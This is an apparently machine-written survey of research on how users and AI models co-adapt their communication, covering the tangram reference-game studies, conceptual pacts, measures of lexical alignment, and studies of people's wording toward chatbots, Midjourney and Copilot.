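# How users and AI models adapt to each other's ways of communicating

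## How speakers and listeners adapt to each other

People who use an AI model repeatedly learn how it tends to interpret their requests, examples and corrections, and they change how they phrase and present them. The model can also change, within a conversation or between versions, partly in response to what users do. This two-way process is called co-adaptation. Most of the ideas for studying it come from psychology, where experimenters since the 1960s have watched pairs of people work out how to talk about unfamiliar things. The main question is whether users and models settle on ways of communicating that serve the user or drift into misunderstanding.

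Suppose a user asks an assistant for a "short summary" of a document and gets three paragraphs. She wanted something to paste into a message, so the next time she asks for "two sentences". That works, and she keeps doing it. Months later, the developer retrains the assistant on many conversations, including hers, and it learns that people who want something very brief give a number of sentences. It may also learn that "short summary" means three paragraphs, the interpretation she had to work around, because by then most people who still use the phrase are content with that length.

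### The steps of the loop and the speeds at which a model changes

The loop has five steps. The user has an intent and puts it into a message. The model interprets the message by estimating what she wants from wording, examples, feedback and context, which is called intent inference. The model then produces an output. The user compares the output with what she wanted and revises either this one request or her general idea of how to ask. She never sees the model's interpretation, so her next message rests on a guess about it. If she asks for a short answer and gets three paragraphs, the model may have counted three paragraphs as short, or it may have given the word "short" little weight compared with completeness.

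A model can adapt to its users on three timescales. The fastest is within a conversation, where earlier turns stay in the model's input and shape its later output, while its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. Hua and Artzi (2024) study this in-context adaptation in *Talk Less, Interact Better* and point out that it avoids the cost of updating a large model. Adaptation through stored memory is slower. Some assistants keep notes about a user, such as "prefers two sentences", and feed them into that user's later conversations, but the notes don't affect other users. Retraining is the slowest, and it involves the developer changing the weights using data from many users. One common method rewards a model for the answers that people prefer. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that this could push models towards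 a user's own expressions, if people like such answers.

A user can change what happens in a conversation within a minute, but she has almost no effect on retraining. The retrained model will still apply what it learned from many users to its conversations with her and everyone else. Some research systems don't separate these timescales so clearly. The model in *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019) kept learning during a game with a single human partner, whose messages grew shorter as the model became more accurate. Hua and Artzi describe its method as continual updating of the weights, so in this case a normally slow mechanism worked at the speed of conversation.

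### Co-adaptation and what resembles it

In co-adaptation, two parties each change their behaviour in response to the other's changes. Two other processes leave much the same trail of messages.

Learning by the user alone can look like mutual adaptation. If the model stays fixed and the user gets better at prompting it, her requests change and the outputs improve, just as they would if both were adapting. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by resending an old message after the history has built up and checking whether the model now responds to it differently. If it doesn't, only the user has learned.

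A user may also change her request because she has worked out what she wants. For example, she asks for a short answer, gets three paragraphs, and realises that she only needed the conclusion. Her next message differs because her intent has changed, and she may have learned nothing about how the model interprets the word "short". Researchers can seldom tell from logs of real conversations whether a user learned about the model or changed her intent, since nobody recorded the original intent.

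Psychologists avoid that problem by telling the speaker what to communicate, so they know what each message is meant to convey. In a reference game, one partner (the director or speaker) privately learns which item in a set is the target and describes it so that the other (the matcher or listener) can pick it out. In a repeated reference game, the same items return each round, so the experimenter can see how a pair's wording for them changes.

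### Grounding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. Both must come to believe that he is talking about his feet; it is not enough for Barbara to work this out privately. That belief then becomes part of their common ground, the knowledge they take to be shared. Grounding is the process of adding to common ground by asking questions, acknowledging what was said and repairing misunderstandings. Each person also relies on a partner model, a set of beliefs about what the other knows and how they will interpret what is said, so Alan would probably not say "my dogs" to someone who had just mentioned owning two terriers.

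In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs describe how a speaker and listener settle on a description together. The speaker presents a description, *x*, and the listener judges it. She can accept it outright with an "okay", or implicitly by letting the talk continue. If she doesn't accept it, one of them repairs it into a corrected version *x′*, expands it into *x + y*, or replaces it with a different description *z*. They judge the new version in the same way, and repeat the process until both accept one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs were arguing against what they named the literary model of reference, in which a speaker issues a noun phrase as if writing for a distant reader and the listener either understands it or doesn't.

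In one transcript, the director describes a figure as a person carrying something that sticks out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asks whether it is the guy pointing to the left. It is, and on the next trial the director adopts the matcher's wording, calling the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that speakers offer descriptions that need fixing because people try to minimise the two partners' combined effort. A perfect opening description takes planning time that the speaker may not have, and it may be too long to follow in one piece. Often he cannot know in advance what the listener will accept, so a rough attempt that she can correct takes less effort overall. How much checking the pair then does depends on what is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of two people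 arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway and punctuality hardly matters, he needs less evidence that the other has understood. The amount of checking also depends on the medium, which determines how quickly each can show the other that a message has been understood.

Accommodation, which some studies call convergence or entrainment, is a looser term for any observable shift in style or word choice towards the partner's, whatever its cause. The effect on vocabulary is large. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical entrainment in spontaneous dialog*, notes that people's terms for the same thing vary a great deal between conversations but little within one.

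### The tangram experiments

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account on eight pairs of Stanford students. The partners sat with an opaque screen between them, and each had the same twelve cards showing tangrams, black figures assembled from seven simple shapes. These figures tend to suggest a person or an animal without clearly depicting one. One partner, the director, had cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matching cards the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. The six rounds took about 25 minutes, and the error rate was only 2%.

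On the first trial, directors used an average of 41 words per figure. By the sixth they used 8, and their speaking turns had dropped from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as a person who was ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial he said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", his voice rising as if to check, and by the sixth he said just "the ice skater". Matchers also asked for more description less often, on 36% of placements in the first trial and 3% in the last. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says "okay", rose from 18% of placements to 84%.

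Practice alone does not seem to explain why the descriptions got shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their phrases only if their listeners could speak back. Their own data also count against the idea that people say just enough to distinguish the target from the remaining cards. If they did, descriptions should shrink from the first position to the twelfth by about the same amount on every trial, because fewer cards remain as a trial goes on. They shrank by 4.6 words per position on the first trial and by 0.4 on the sixth. An 8-word description has less room to shrink than a 41-word one, which may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the idea that the pairs had by then settled on names that no longer depended on which other cards were left.

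Eight pairs is a small sample, but later studies found the same pattern. In *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair went from 54 words and six turns on a figure to 11 words by the third trial and four by the sixth. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) ran a much larger replication, reported in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*. They paired strangers online, gave them a chat box and the same twelve tangrams, and analysed 83 pairs. Each pair completed 72 trials in six blocks, with every figure serving as the target once per block. After each trial the director saw which figure the matcher had clicked, and the matcher saw which one was right.

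Descriptions shrank again, and the larger sample let Hawkins and colleagues examine how. The share of matchers who sent at least one message also fell, from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last. Directors shortened their description of a figure more after the matcher had picked it correctly than after a mistake. A mistake did not make directors wordier on the next trial, when the target was a different figure, so they were responding to the trouble with that particular figure and not just being more careful after an error. Directors dropped whole phrases together rather than words at random, and they kept nouns the most. Between the first block and the last, they cut 59% of their nouns and over 90% of their pronouns, conjunctions and articles.

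Hawkins and colleagues calculated these numbers after removing eight pairs who got more than a third of the trials wrong in most blocks, because those pairs seemed to be guessing or rushing. Removing them is sensible for studying how successful names form, but it means the corpus provides little evidence about pairs who kept talking and never came to understand each other.

### Conventions and conceptual pacts

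Most of this research uses the concept of convention from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. A convention pairs a wording with a meaning, and each side follows it because it expects the other to. Lewis also analysed conventions with a formal game between a sender and a receiver, but the reference-game studies mostly use only two of their properties. Conventions are arbitrary, in that other pairings would have worked equally well, and stable, in that nobody has a reason to depart from one once it is in place.

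Hawkins and colleagues turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and measured how close the vectors were. Successive descriptions of a figure became steadily more alike within a pair, but descriptions from different pairs became less alike. Speakers often began with overlapping descriptions that mentioned several features and then kept one of them. For example, "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" shrank to "choir singer", while several other pairs settled on "ghost" or "angel" for the same sort of figure.

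The name a pair settles on for a figure is arbitrary but partly predictable. A word was more likely to last if the director had used it for only one figure in the first block than if the director had used it for many. The most distinctive word in an opening description survived to the end in roughly 24% to 31% of cases, compared with 3% to 7% for a word drawn at random from the same description. The final name therefore depends heavily on how the director happened to word the first description, and a pair can keep a name that works well enough without ever trying a better one.

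Hawkins and colleagues could not determine why different pairs settle on different labels. Each speaker may start with a favourite label but use a long description until the label seems safe to use. Or speakers may have no firm preference, try something, and stick with whatever works. The data rule out only the possibility that everyone starts with the same strong preference.

A conceptual pact is a convention that one particular pair builds from their shared history. The term comes from Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, who in 1996 described pacts as temporary, flexible agreements to view an object in a certain way. Hawkins and colleagues credit them with showing that the same two people keep using a label after the context that made it necessary has changed. A pair that needed "loafer" to single out one shoe among several may keep saying "loafer" when only one shoe is left and "shoe" would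 do. Pacts are also tied to the partner, so the established labels do not carry over when a new matcher joins.

Hua and Artzi borrow the example of a bedridden patient who first asks a home nurse for the back pain medicine in the small blue bottle, and after a week asks for "my back meds". A replacement nurse would presumably need the full description.

Researchers use "convention" and "pact" differently. Hawkins and colleagues use "ad hoc convention" and "pact" for the same thing. Others, including Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, keep "convention" for word meanings that a whole language community shares and treat a pact as a different kind of thing. Here, "pact" means a convention that only two parties hold.

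### Priming or reasoning about the partner

Psychologists agree that conversation partners' language converges, but they disagree about why. One account, based on Clark's work, is that people choose words with their partner in mind, drawing on what they have already established together. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, think this account credits speakers with far more calculation than they need. They attribute convergence to priming, in which hearing a word or sentence pattern makes it easier to produce the same one next.

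In Garrod and Pickering's account, priming operates at several levels at once, from grammar and vocabulary up to each person's mental picture of the situation, and agreement at one level encourages agreement at the others. A simple repair routine deals with mismatches, and people model the other's state of mind only when these low-effort mechanisms fail. Part of the argument is that keeping one picture of the situation for talking and another for understanding a partner would double the work. In *Why is conversation so easy?* (2004), they add that conversation ought to be harder than giving a speech but plainly isn't, which they attribute to automatic alignment.

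Their main illustration is a maze game in which two players in separate rooms tell each other where they are. Some pairs came to describe positions by shape ("upside down T shape"), others by paths and counts, and both members of a pair used the same scheme. The transcript also shows a limit of shared wording. The players agree early on that one of them is "one along" and "one up". About thirty utterances later, that player insists he is two along and two up, because he counts the first box as one. They had been using the same words but counting differently, and had to discuss where to start counting to sort it out.

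In the same journal, Brennan and Metzing (2004) objected that the theory ignores evidence that people flexibly adapt how they process language to specific partners. Another commentary, *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), argued for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully conscious and deliberate. Pickering and Garrod replied in *The interactive-alignment model*, defending a minimal role for modelling the other person.

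The theories conflict most directly over whether labels are specific to a partner. *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) distinguishes two explanations for a repeated label. It may rest on precedent, an association between the object and the expression, or on an agreement with a particular person. If only precedent mattered, a speaker who had said "the ice skater" five times should also say it to a newcomer, since the phrase is just as primed. According to Hawkins and colleagues' summary of the research, labels do not transfer in that way. A pure priming theory also has trouble explaining their own feedback result. The theory predicts that people will repeat words, but gives no obvious reason why they should cut more of them after a success than after a failure. The director in their chat game could not be interrupted halfway through a message, so he must have planned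 the shorter version in advance, using earlier success as evidence that it would be enough.

Speakers can do all this without working out in detail what their partner is thinking. A speaker who simply remembers that "ice skater" worked with this person would behave in much the same way. Jones and colleagues list several proposals of this kind, such as rules of thumb about how often a word has come up and simple social rules. Most likely, priming makes a partner's words easy to reuse, while some memory of what has worked, and with whom, determines which words a speaker can drop. The difference matters for language models because they have the whole conversation in their input and can easily copy earlier words, so such copying is not evidence that a model keeps track of its partner.

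### How researchers measure adaptation

Suppose a speaker has to single out the same lamp from a set of photographs in four consecutive rounds. The table gives an invented series of descriptions and their scores on the usual measures. Each score compares a description with the one from the round before. The last row shows an alternative round 4, in which the speaker departs from the earlier descriptions.

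| Round | Description | Words | Word novelty | Content words reused | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the tall lamp with a bent neck and a green shade | 11 | – | – | – |
| 2 | the lamp with a bent neck | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | the bent neck | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | bent neck | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 (other ending) | the crooked lamp | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |

Success rate, or accuracy, is the share of trials on which the listener picks the right item. It has to be reported with every other measure, because a speaker can always shorten a message by leaving out what the listener needs to identify the item. Message length is the word count, which here falls from 11 to 2. Many studies also count turns, because a short description saves no effort if the listener has to ask four questions about it.

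The length of a description doesn't show whether a speaker has kept an established name or switched to a new one. "The crooked lamp" is as short as "the bent neck", but a listener used to the old name has to work out again what the new one refers to. Hua and Artzi devised the word novelty rate to measure such changes. It counts the words a speaker has inserted or substituted since last describing the same item, ignores dropped words, and adjusts for length. Shortening a description by only dropping words therefore scores zero, while switching from "the bent neck" to "the crooked lamp" replaces two words out of three. The switch would count as a smaller change in the vector comparison that Hawkins and colleagues used, because "bent" and "crooked" have similar uses and so would have similar vectors.

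Lexical overlap looks at the same thing from the other side, and its definition varies. Zeng and colleagues take the content words that the current description shares with the previous one and divide by the number of content words in the current one:

overlap = shared content words ÷ content words in the current description

Dropping words doesn't lower the score on this formula, so the lamp series scores 1.00 throughout. Jones and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two descriptions combined. Dropped words do lower this score, so the lamp series scores between 0.50 and 0.67 even though the speaker never introduces a new word.

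The formula used to measure word overlap can change what a study appears to find. Jones and colleagues had human pairs describe ten tangrams over five blocks, swapping roles every round. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93%, description length fell from 20 words to 6, and Jaccard overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43. Zeng and colleagues gave 32 human pairs a harder set, twelve pictures of baskets over four rounds. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points a round and the pairs used about 75 fewer words each round, but overlap on their measure stayed flat. The two results may not conflict, because Jaccard overlap goes up when descriptions stop shrinking, even if the speaker was reusing old words all along.

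High overlap can also arise because two people are describing the same thing, as when both call a lamp a "lamp". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with pseudo-pairs, which match a round from one real pair with a round from another pair describing the same target at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers have had practice with the target, but not with each other. Any overlap between them must come from the task or from general habits of speech, so only the extra overlap in real pairs can count as evidence of a pact. Among people, that extra overlap was clear and grew over the session. In pairs of AI agents playing a version of the same game, overlap was close to the maximum whether or not the two had played together.

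## How people change their wording for a machine

People who talk to a machine change how much they say, how they build their sentences, how polite they are and, when speaking aloud, how carefully they pronounce words. Many know they do this. In *What should I say?*, Adkins (2024) surveyed about 100 adults, and 68 of the 89 who answered a question about rephrasing agreed that they do it to help an AI understand them. With chat systems, they most often reported changing the length of their sentences, followed by their use of filler words. With voice assistants, they most often reported enunciating more clearly.

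A survey can't show why people change their wording for a machine. Experimenters began studying the reasons decades ago, when programs that accepted typed English couldn't handle many of the ways people phrased a request.

### Picking up a program's vocabulary

In *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand* (Zoltan-Ford, 1991), 48 adults from the Baltimore business community played employees of an inventory department. They worked through 30 memos, such as one about whether the stock of memo pads would cover an order, by typing or speaking to a program that appeared to understand English. A hidden experimenter was translating their messages into commands. The program wrote full sentences to half of the participants ("Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?") and clipped phrases to the rest ("Enter, change or display product?"). Half of each group could word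 their requests however they liked. The others got an error message unless they used the program's own vocabulary and phrasing, and nobody had told them about this rule.

Users closely matched the length of the program's messages. Theirs averaged 4.9 words with the full-sentence version, whose messages averaged 5.1, and 3.1 words with the clipped version, whose messages averaged 2.9. When users could phrase things freely, about 78% of their requests contained the program's verb, but only 35% followed its phrasing completely. People added "please", left out a noun, or wrote "I would like to" instead of the program's "I want to". They imitated the program to the same degree whether they typed or spoke.

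Error messages had a much stronger effect on users' wording than imitation did. Among users who got them, about 90% of first attempts at a task followed the program's phrasing, but these users had an average of 10.5 messages rejected each. One user wrote that they needed to know how much the company was charging for small waste paper baskets, and the program replied that it didn't understand. The user then tried "I need to retrieve an item", which worked, although it gave a reader far less information about what the user wanted.

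People also change their wording when told how to speak. In *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004) briefly told users of a spoken information service to "speak simply", and the system rejected conversational requests. All of the users adapted and completed their tasks.

In the 1990s, Sharon Oviatt and colleagues found that people over-articulate when repeating themselves to a speech recogniser that misheard them, slowing down, pausing more and pronouncing sounds more distinctly. This can backfire, because a recogniser trained on ordinary speech may be less accurate on exaggerated speech. People make similar changes for newer devices. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review a 2024 study in which adults and children gave instructions to a voice assistant and to a person. Adults drew out their speech more for the device, while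 children raised their pitch more. Speakers raised their pitch further after a staged recognition failure, and children did so most clearly.

### Beliefs about what the machine can understand

People make some of these changes before the machine has made any mistake, so they must be acting partly on what they expect of it. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*. Participants alternated between naming pictures and selecting the picture their partner had named. They believed the partner was either a person or a computer, but all the partner's messages came from a script, so only the belief varied. In this kind of task, some pictures have two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach", so researchers can count how often a participant reuses the partner's choice.

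Across five experiments, people tended to repeat their partner's word. They did so more when they thought the partner was a computer than when they thought it was a person, and more when the researchers presented the computer as less capable. Wu and Cai review related work by Pearson and colleagues in which people repeated the system's words more when a start-up screen described it as basic rather than advanced.

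Wu and Cai explain this as extra effort for a partner who might not understand. In their model, a speaker weighs how likely the partner is to understand a wording against the effort of producing it. A partner who has just said "coach" knows the word, so repeating it takes little effort and makes misunderstanding less likely. The same explanation covers some human partners, since speakers also reuse the words of a child or an adult non-native speaker more than those of an adult native speaker.

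People also sometimes give a computer more detail than they would give a person. In one of three experiments by Dunn and Cai, also in the review, people typed more unnecessary detail for a supposed computer than for a supposed person, such as "the blue square" when the screen showed only one square. The other two experiments found no such difference.

The evidence on word reuse is mixed too. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes experiments in which people reused a computer's words and sentence structures as much as a human partner's, whether the computer had a humanlike voice or a robotic one that people in a pre-study had rated as less competent. The article attributes the result to priming. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) notes that similar experiments have produced conflicting results about whether beliefs affect reuse. A voice may be a weaker cue to competence than on-screen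 text that describes the system as basic.

People can have beliefs about a listener's vocabulary as well as its overall competence. According to *What Do We See in Them?* (2021), people were more likely to use American terms with an American-accented speech system than with an Irish-accented one.

Wu and Cai argue that the older computer effect arose because people believed the systems were limited, and that it should weaken now that few people think language models use language poorly. They cite a recent study of spoken dialogue in which people reused a partner's sentence structures less, not more, when they believed the partner was artificial.

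People disagree about what a chatbot can handle. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) questioned 63 people before they used a system that answered questions about business travel. Some expected to type only keywords while others expected to write naturally, and some expected an immediate answer while others expected a long series of questions. The length of their messages then varied with the system they were given, averaging 10.2 words with one that answered each question outright and 5.4 with one that took them through a fixed sequence of steps. Much of that gap is probably because the second system asked questions like "How long will your trip last?", which need only short replies. Opening messages differed less, at 10.2 and 8.2 words.

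People with opposite beliefs about a machine can write it the same message. Someone who types "flights paris may" might think the machine only matches keywords, or might trust it to work out the rest.

### Messages to chatbots and to human agents

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) make the most direct comparison with current chatbots. They took real service conversations, some with human agents and some with chatbots built on large language models, and had another language model score each user message from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

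| Dimension | Messages to human agents, compared with messages to chatbots |
|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher |
| Grammatical fluency | 5.3% higher |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher |
| Informativeness | 0.5% lower (not significant) |
| Explicitness | 0.5% lower (not significant) |
| Emotional intensity | 0.9% lower (not significant) |

People were less courteous and less careful about grammar with chatbots than with human agents, but they gave about as much information and stated their requests about as clearly. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, although length was not one of the six dimensions. They compared existing conversations, so the people who reached a human agent may have had different problems from those who talked to a chatbot.

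People may be less polite to a chatbot because they think it won't mind. A belief that the machine is less competent doesn't easily explain the drop in politeness, since "please" doesn't help any listener understand a request. Zhang and Yu describe an earlier study by Gnewuch and colleagues of customer services that combined bots and human staff. Customers who knew that a human was involved wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. Participants in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), who had worked with both a chatbot and a human partner, gave similar reasons. One was "not as afraid" of being direct with the chatbot, and another had not wanted to impose restrictions on the human. Making the chatbot friendlier may not change much. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that a friendly style had no significant effect on the number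 or length of the messages people sent.

These differences matter to developers who train a chatbot on conversations between people. Zhang and Yu tested the effect on a small language model, Mistral-7B, which had to choose the intent of a user's first message from a fixed list. They trained it on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They then had a language model rewrite the training messages in two other styles, minimal and enriched. In their example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the minimal style and a more formal request with an added thank-you in the enriched style.

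Training on the originals and both sets of rewrites raised accuracy by 2.9% relative to training on the originals alone. Training only on the minimal rewrites lowered it by 2.6%, and training only on the enriched ones lowered it by 1.8%. The minimal rewrites may have lowered accuracy because they exaggerated the style they were meant to imitate, that of messages people send to chatbots. They scored 15.8% lower than the originals on grammar and 12.8% lower on variety of vocabulary, whereas real messages to chatbots scored only about 5% and 1% lower than messages to human agents. Zhang and Yu conclude that a variety of styles helps the model. The combined set also had about three times as many training messages, which may account for some of the gain.

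Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting messages at run time, without changing the model. If a message scored 2 or lower on grammar, politeness or vocabulary, a language model rewrote it in the style of messages to human agents before the trained model received it. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. They think the rewriting may have obscured cues to what the user wanted.

### Style and rate of accommodation

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) seems at first to contradict them, finding that people accommodate a chatbot about as much as they accommodate another person. The study sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For comparison, it used two sets of English conversations between people, everyday dialogues for language learners (DailyDialog) and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

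Blevins measured how much more likely speaker B is to use a feature when speaker A has just used it:

accommodation of B to A = P(B uses the feature, given that A just did) − P(B uses the feature)

The features were 100 common nouns, nearly all chosen because they had synonyms, and classes of function words, such as articles and pronouns. A score of zero means that A's usage did not affect B's.

| Who is accommodating whom | Function words | Nouns |
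|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help, Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving help, Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users on function words and three times as high on nouns, and it scored higher in all eight languages. Users scored close to what people score when talking to each other. The main exception was negation, where users scored 0.081 with ChatGPT and people scored roughly zero with each other. The scores did not consistently rise or fall as conversations went on.

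These results are compatible with *Mind the Gap* because a person's style and their rate of accommodation are different quantities. Suppose a user writes "please" in 60% of her messages to human agents and 40% of her messages to a chatbot. Just after the other party writes "please", the figures rise to 64% and 44%. She is much less polite to the chatbot, which is the sort of difference Zhang and Yu measured. But her accommodation score is 0.04 in both cases, because the formula subtracts her usual level with that partner. Both findings can therefore be true, but the two studies looked at different features and different users, so they don't show that individual people behave like this.

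Blevins's comparison also has a problem with message length. The formula is equivalent to:

accommodation of B to A = P(A does not use the feature) × [P(B uses it, given that A did) − P(B uses it, given that A didn't)]

If 98% of ChatGPT's long replies contain an article, the first term of the score is 0.02. A user who is 50 percentage points more likely to use an article after seeing one would score only 0.01. In a chat where half of the messages contain an article, the same responsiveness would score 0.25. Users may therefore respond to ChatGPT's function words more strongly than their scores suggest. Long replies could also inflate ChatGPT's noun score, because a long reply to a question about code will probably contain the word "code" whether or not the model is imitating the user. All the WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so newer models might behave differently.

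Blevins discusses a 2021 study in which Bhatt and Rios found that people accommodated chatbots differently from how they accommodated humans. Bhatt and Rios attributed this to the chatbots' often incoherent replies. Blevins suggests that people carry over their habits from human conversation once a model is fluent enough. That would also fit Wu and Cai's view that the older computer effect depended on the machines being limited.

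### Completing a request or suiting the model

A user who rewords a request may be completing it, by adding something about what she wants that a human reader would also have needed to know. Or she may be suiting the model, with wording that gets a better result from this particular system but tells a human reader nothing more about what she wants. The two are easy to distinguish in Zoltan-Ford's experiment, because the memos fixed what each user had to find out. The switch from asking about the price of waste baskets to "I need to retrieve an item" only suited the program.

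*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) is an early study of how people adapt their wording to a model in everyday use. The researchers collected prompts from January to March 2023 on a public chat server where people used Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions. Midjourney answered each prompt with four images, and users could request a higher-resolution version (an "upscale") of one they liked. The researchers took this request as a sign that the image matched what the user wanted. The model stayed fixed, so only the users could adapt.

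The researchers first grouped each user's prompts into threads, meaning successive attempts at one picture. Two consecutive prompts belonged to the same thread if one contained the other, or if the words they shared made up more than 30% of the distinct words in the two. This produced 107,051 threads, most with only one or two prompts. To see how prompts changed, the researchers followed the 645 threads that had at least ten prompts.

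Prompts in these threads grew longer, with longer and more complex sentences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as evidence that users were adding details they had left out. The prompts also repeated more words and contained a growing share of "magic words", such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which people add in the hope of a better image although they describe little of the scene. The prompts became more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, as well. The researchers interpret these last three changes as users adopting language that suits Midjourney.

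The tangram pairs could shorten their descriptions because the matcher remembered the earlier rounds. Midjourney worked only from the current prompt, so users had to restate everything each time.

Upscaled prompts differed from the others in the same directions, but only slightly. They averaged 16.7 words against 14.8, and magic words made up 10.9% of them against 9.6%. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had upscaled an image 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

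The evidence that users changed their prompts to suit the model is weaker than the evidence that prompts changed. The researchers counted a word as magic if it appeared at least 1,000 times in the prompts and was over 100 times more common there than in Google's word counts. Their list of 175 includes "8k" and "octane", but also "dinosaur", "tattoo" and "watercolor", which describe what the user wants to see. When they repeated the analysis on prompts for another image generator, Stable Diffusion, most of the trends held, but the use of magic words did not rise steadily. The predictability of prompts, measured with GPT-2, is also doubtful evidence, because users were writing for a different model and longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway.

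One check supports their interpretation. They had a model caption the images, and the captions of upscaled images contained slightly fewer magic words and repeated words than the captions of other images. The extra words in successful prompts therefore don't seem to correspond to extra content in the pictures.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that prompts tended to get longer in threads that started with short ones and shorter in threads that started with long ones, ending at similar lengths. They suggest that users were converging on a range that works well. But they had sorted the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first. If prompt lengths merely fluctuated around an average, the threads where prompts grew would still tend to be those that started short. They conclude that users both add details and adapt to the model, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.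 They also warn against training on such prompts uncritically.

One of their threads shows why it is hard to tell. It began with "walking tiger from side simple vector clean lines logo 2d royal luxurious 4k", followed by three more versions. Nobody recorded the real reasons for the changes, so the last two columns of the table give possible reasons for each one.

| Version | Main changes | If the user was completing or changing the request | If the user was suiting Midjourney |
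|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adds "in white background" | They had forgotten to mention the background | Midjourney drew scenery where a designer would have left a logo's background blank |
| 3 | "Running" replaces "walking"; adds "png" | They decided that the tiger should run, and wanted a png file | "Walking" gave a tiger that stood still, and they hoped "png" would give a clean cut-out |
| 4 | Adds "jumping", "with open mouth" and "gold and black"; drops "png" | They thought of a livelier pose and chose the colours | "Running" still looked stiff, and "royal luxurious" had not produced rich colours |

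Counting features doesn't show why the user changed the prompt. "Background" is on the list of magic words, so the second version raises their share from 2 words in 13 to 3 in 16, which counts as suiting the model. But the prompt is also longer, and that counts as adding detail. A researcher could learn more by asking the user about each change, by trying all four versions on another model, or by giving the user a target picture at the start, as in a reference game. If that picture had shown a walking tiger, the user would almost certainly have switched to "running" to suit Midjourney.

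## Whether users keep adapting or settle into habits

Two studies from 2026 followed the same people over many separate conversations. The studies found that individuals change much less than they would if, as many people assume, users steadily got better at prompting with experience. The Midjourney study couldn't test that assumption because it followed users through successive attempts at a single picture.

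### Small changes within users

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chat assistant, from January to September 2024. They excluded everyone who had used it in the first three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September to see how overall usage was changing.

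They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. The complexity of people's messages, measured by average sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and the share of tasks completed rose by 0–2%. The corresponding changes in the whole population over the same months were about three times as large, and the differences between infrequent and frequent Copilot users were about ten times as large. The number of messages per conversation rose by about half across the population but fell slightly among people active on 11 to 25 days.

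The population of Copilot users changed mainly because new people arrived. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped users who had been active on only one to four days by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same way that the whole population changed over time, though they had hardly had time to learn from Copilot. Some may have learned from other chatbots first. Heavy users were already writing longer sentences and bringing more complex tasks than other users in the first quarter of their active days.

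This comparison could miss some early learning. If someone uses Copilot on 40 days, her first quarter is ten days, so the baseline already includes whatever she learned in the first week. For people active on four to ten days, the first quarter is only a day or two, but their sentences also lengthened much less than the population's.

The measures are also coarse. They would not detect the change when the user replaced "short summary" with "two sentences", because her sentence length and type of task would have stayed the same. Task completion is an especially doubtful measure, because a language model labelled the conversations and often marked one incomplete when there was no task to complete, as when someone only typed "Hi". Two people who labelled a test sample agreed on only 62% of it. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that an average can stay flat while individuals change in different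 directions.

The number of different kinds of task and subject that people brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their active days.

### Differences between older and newer users

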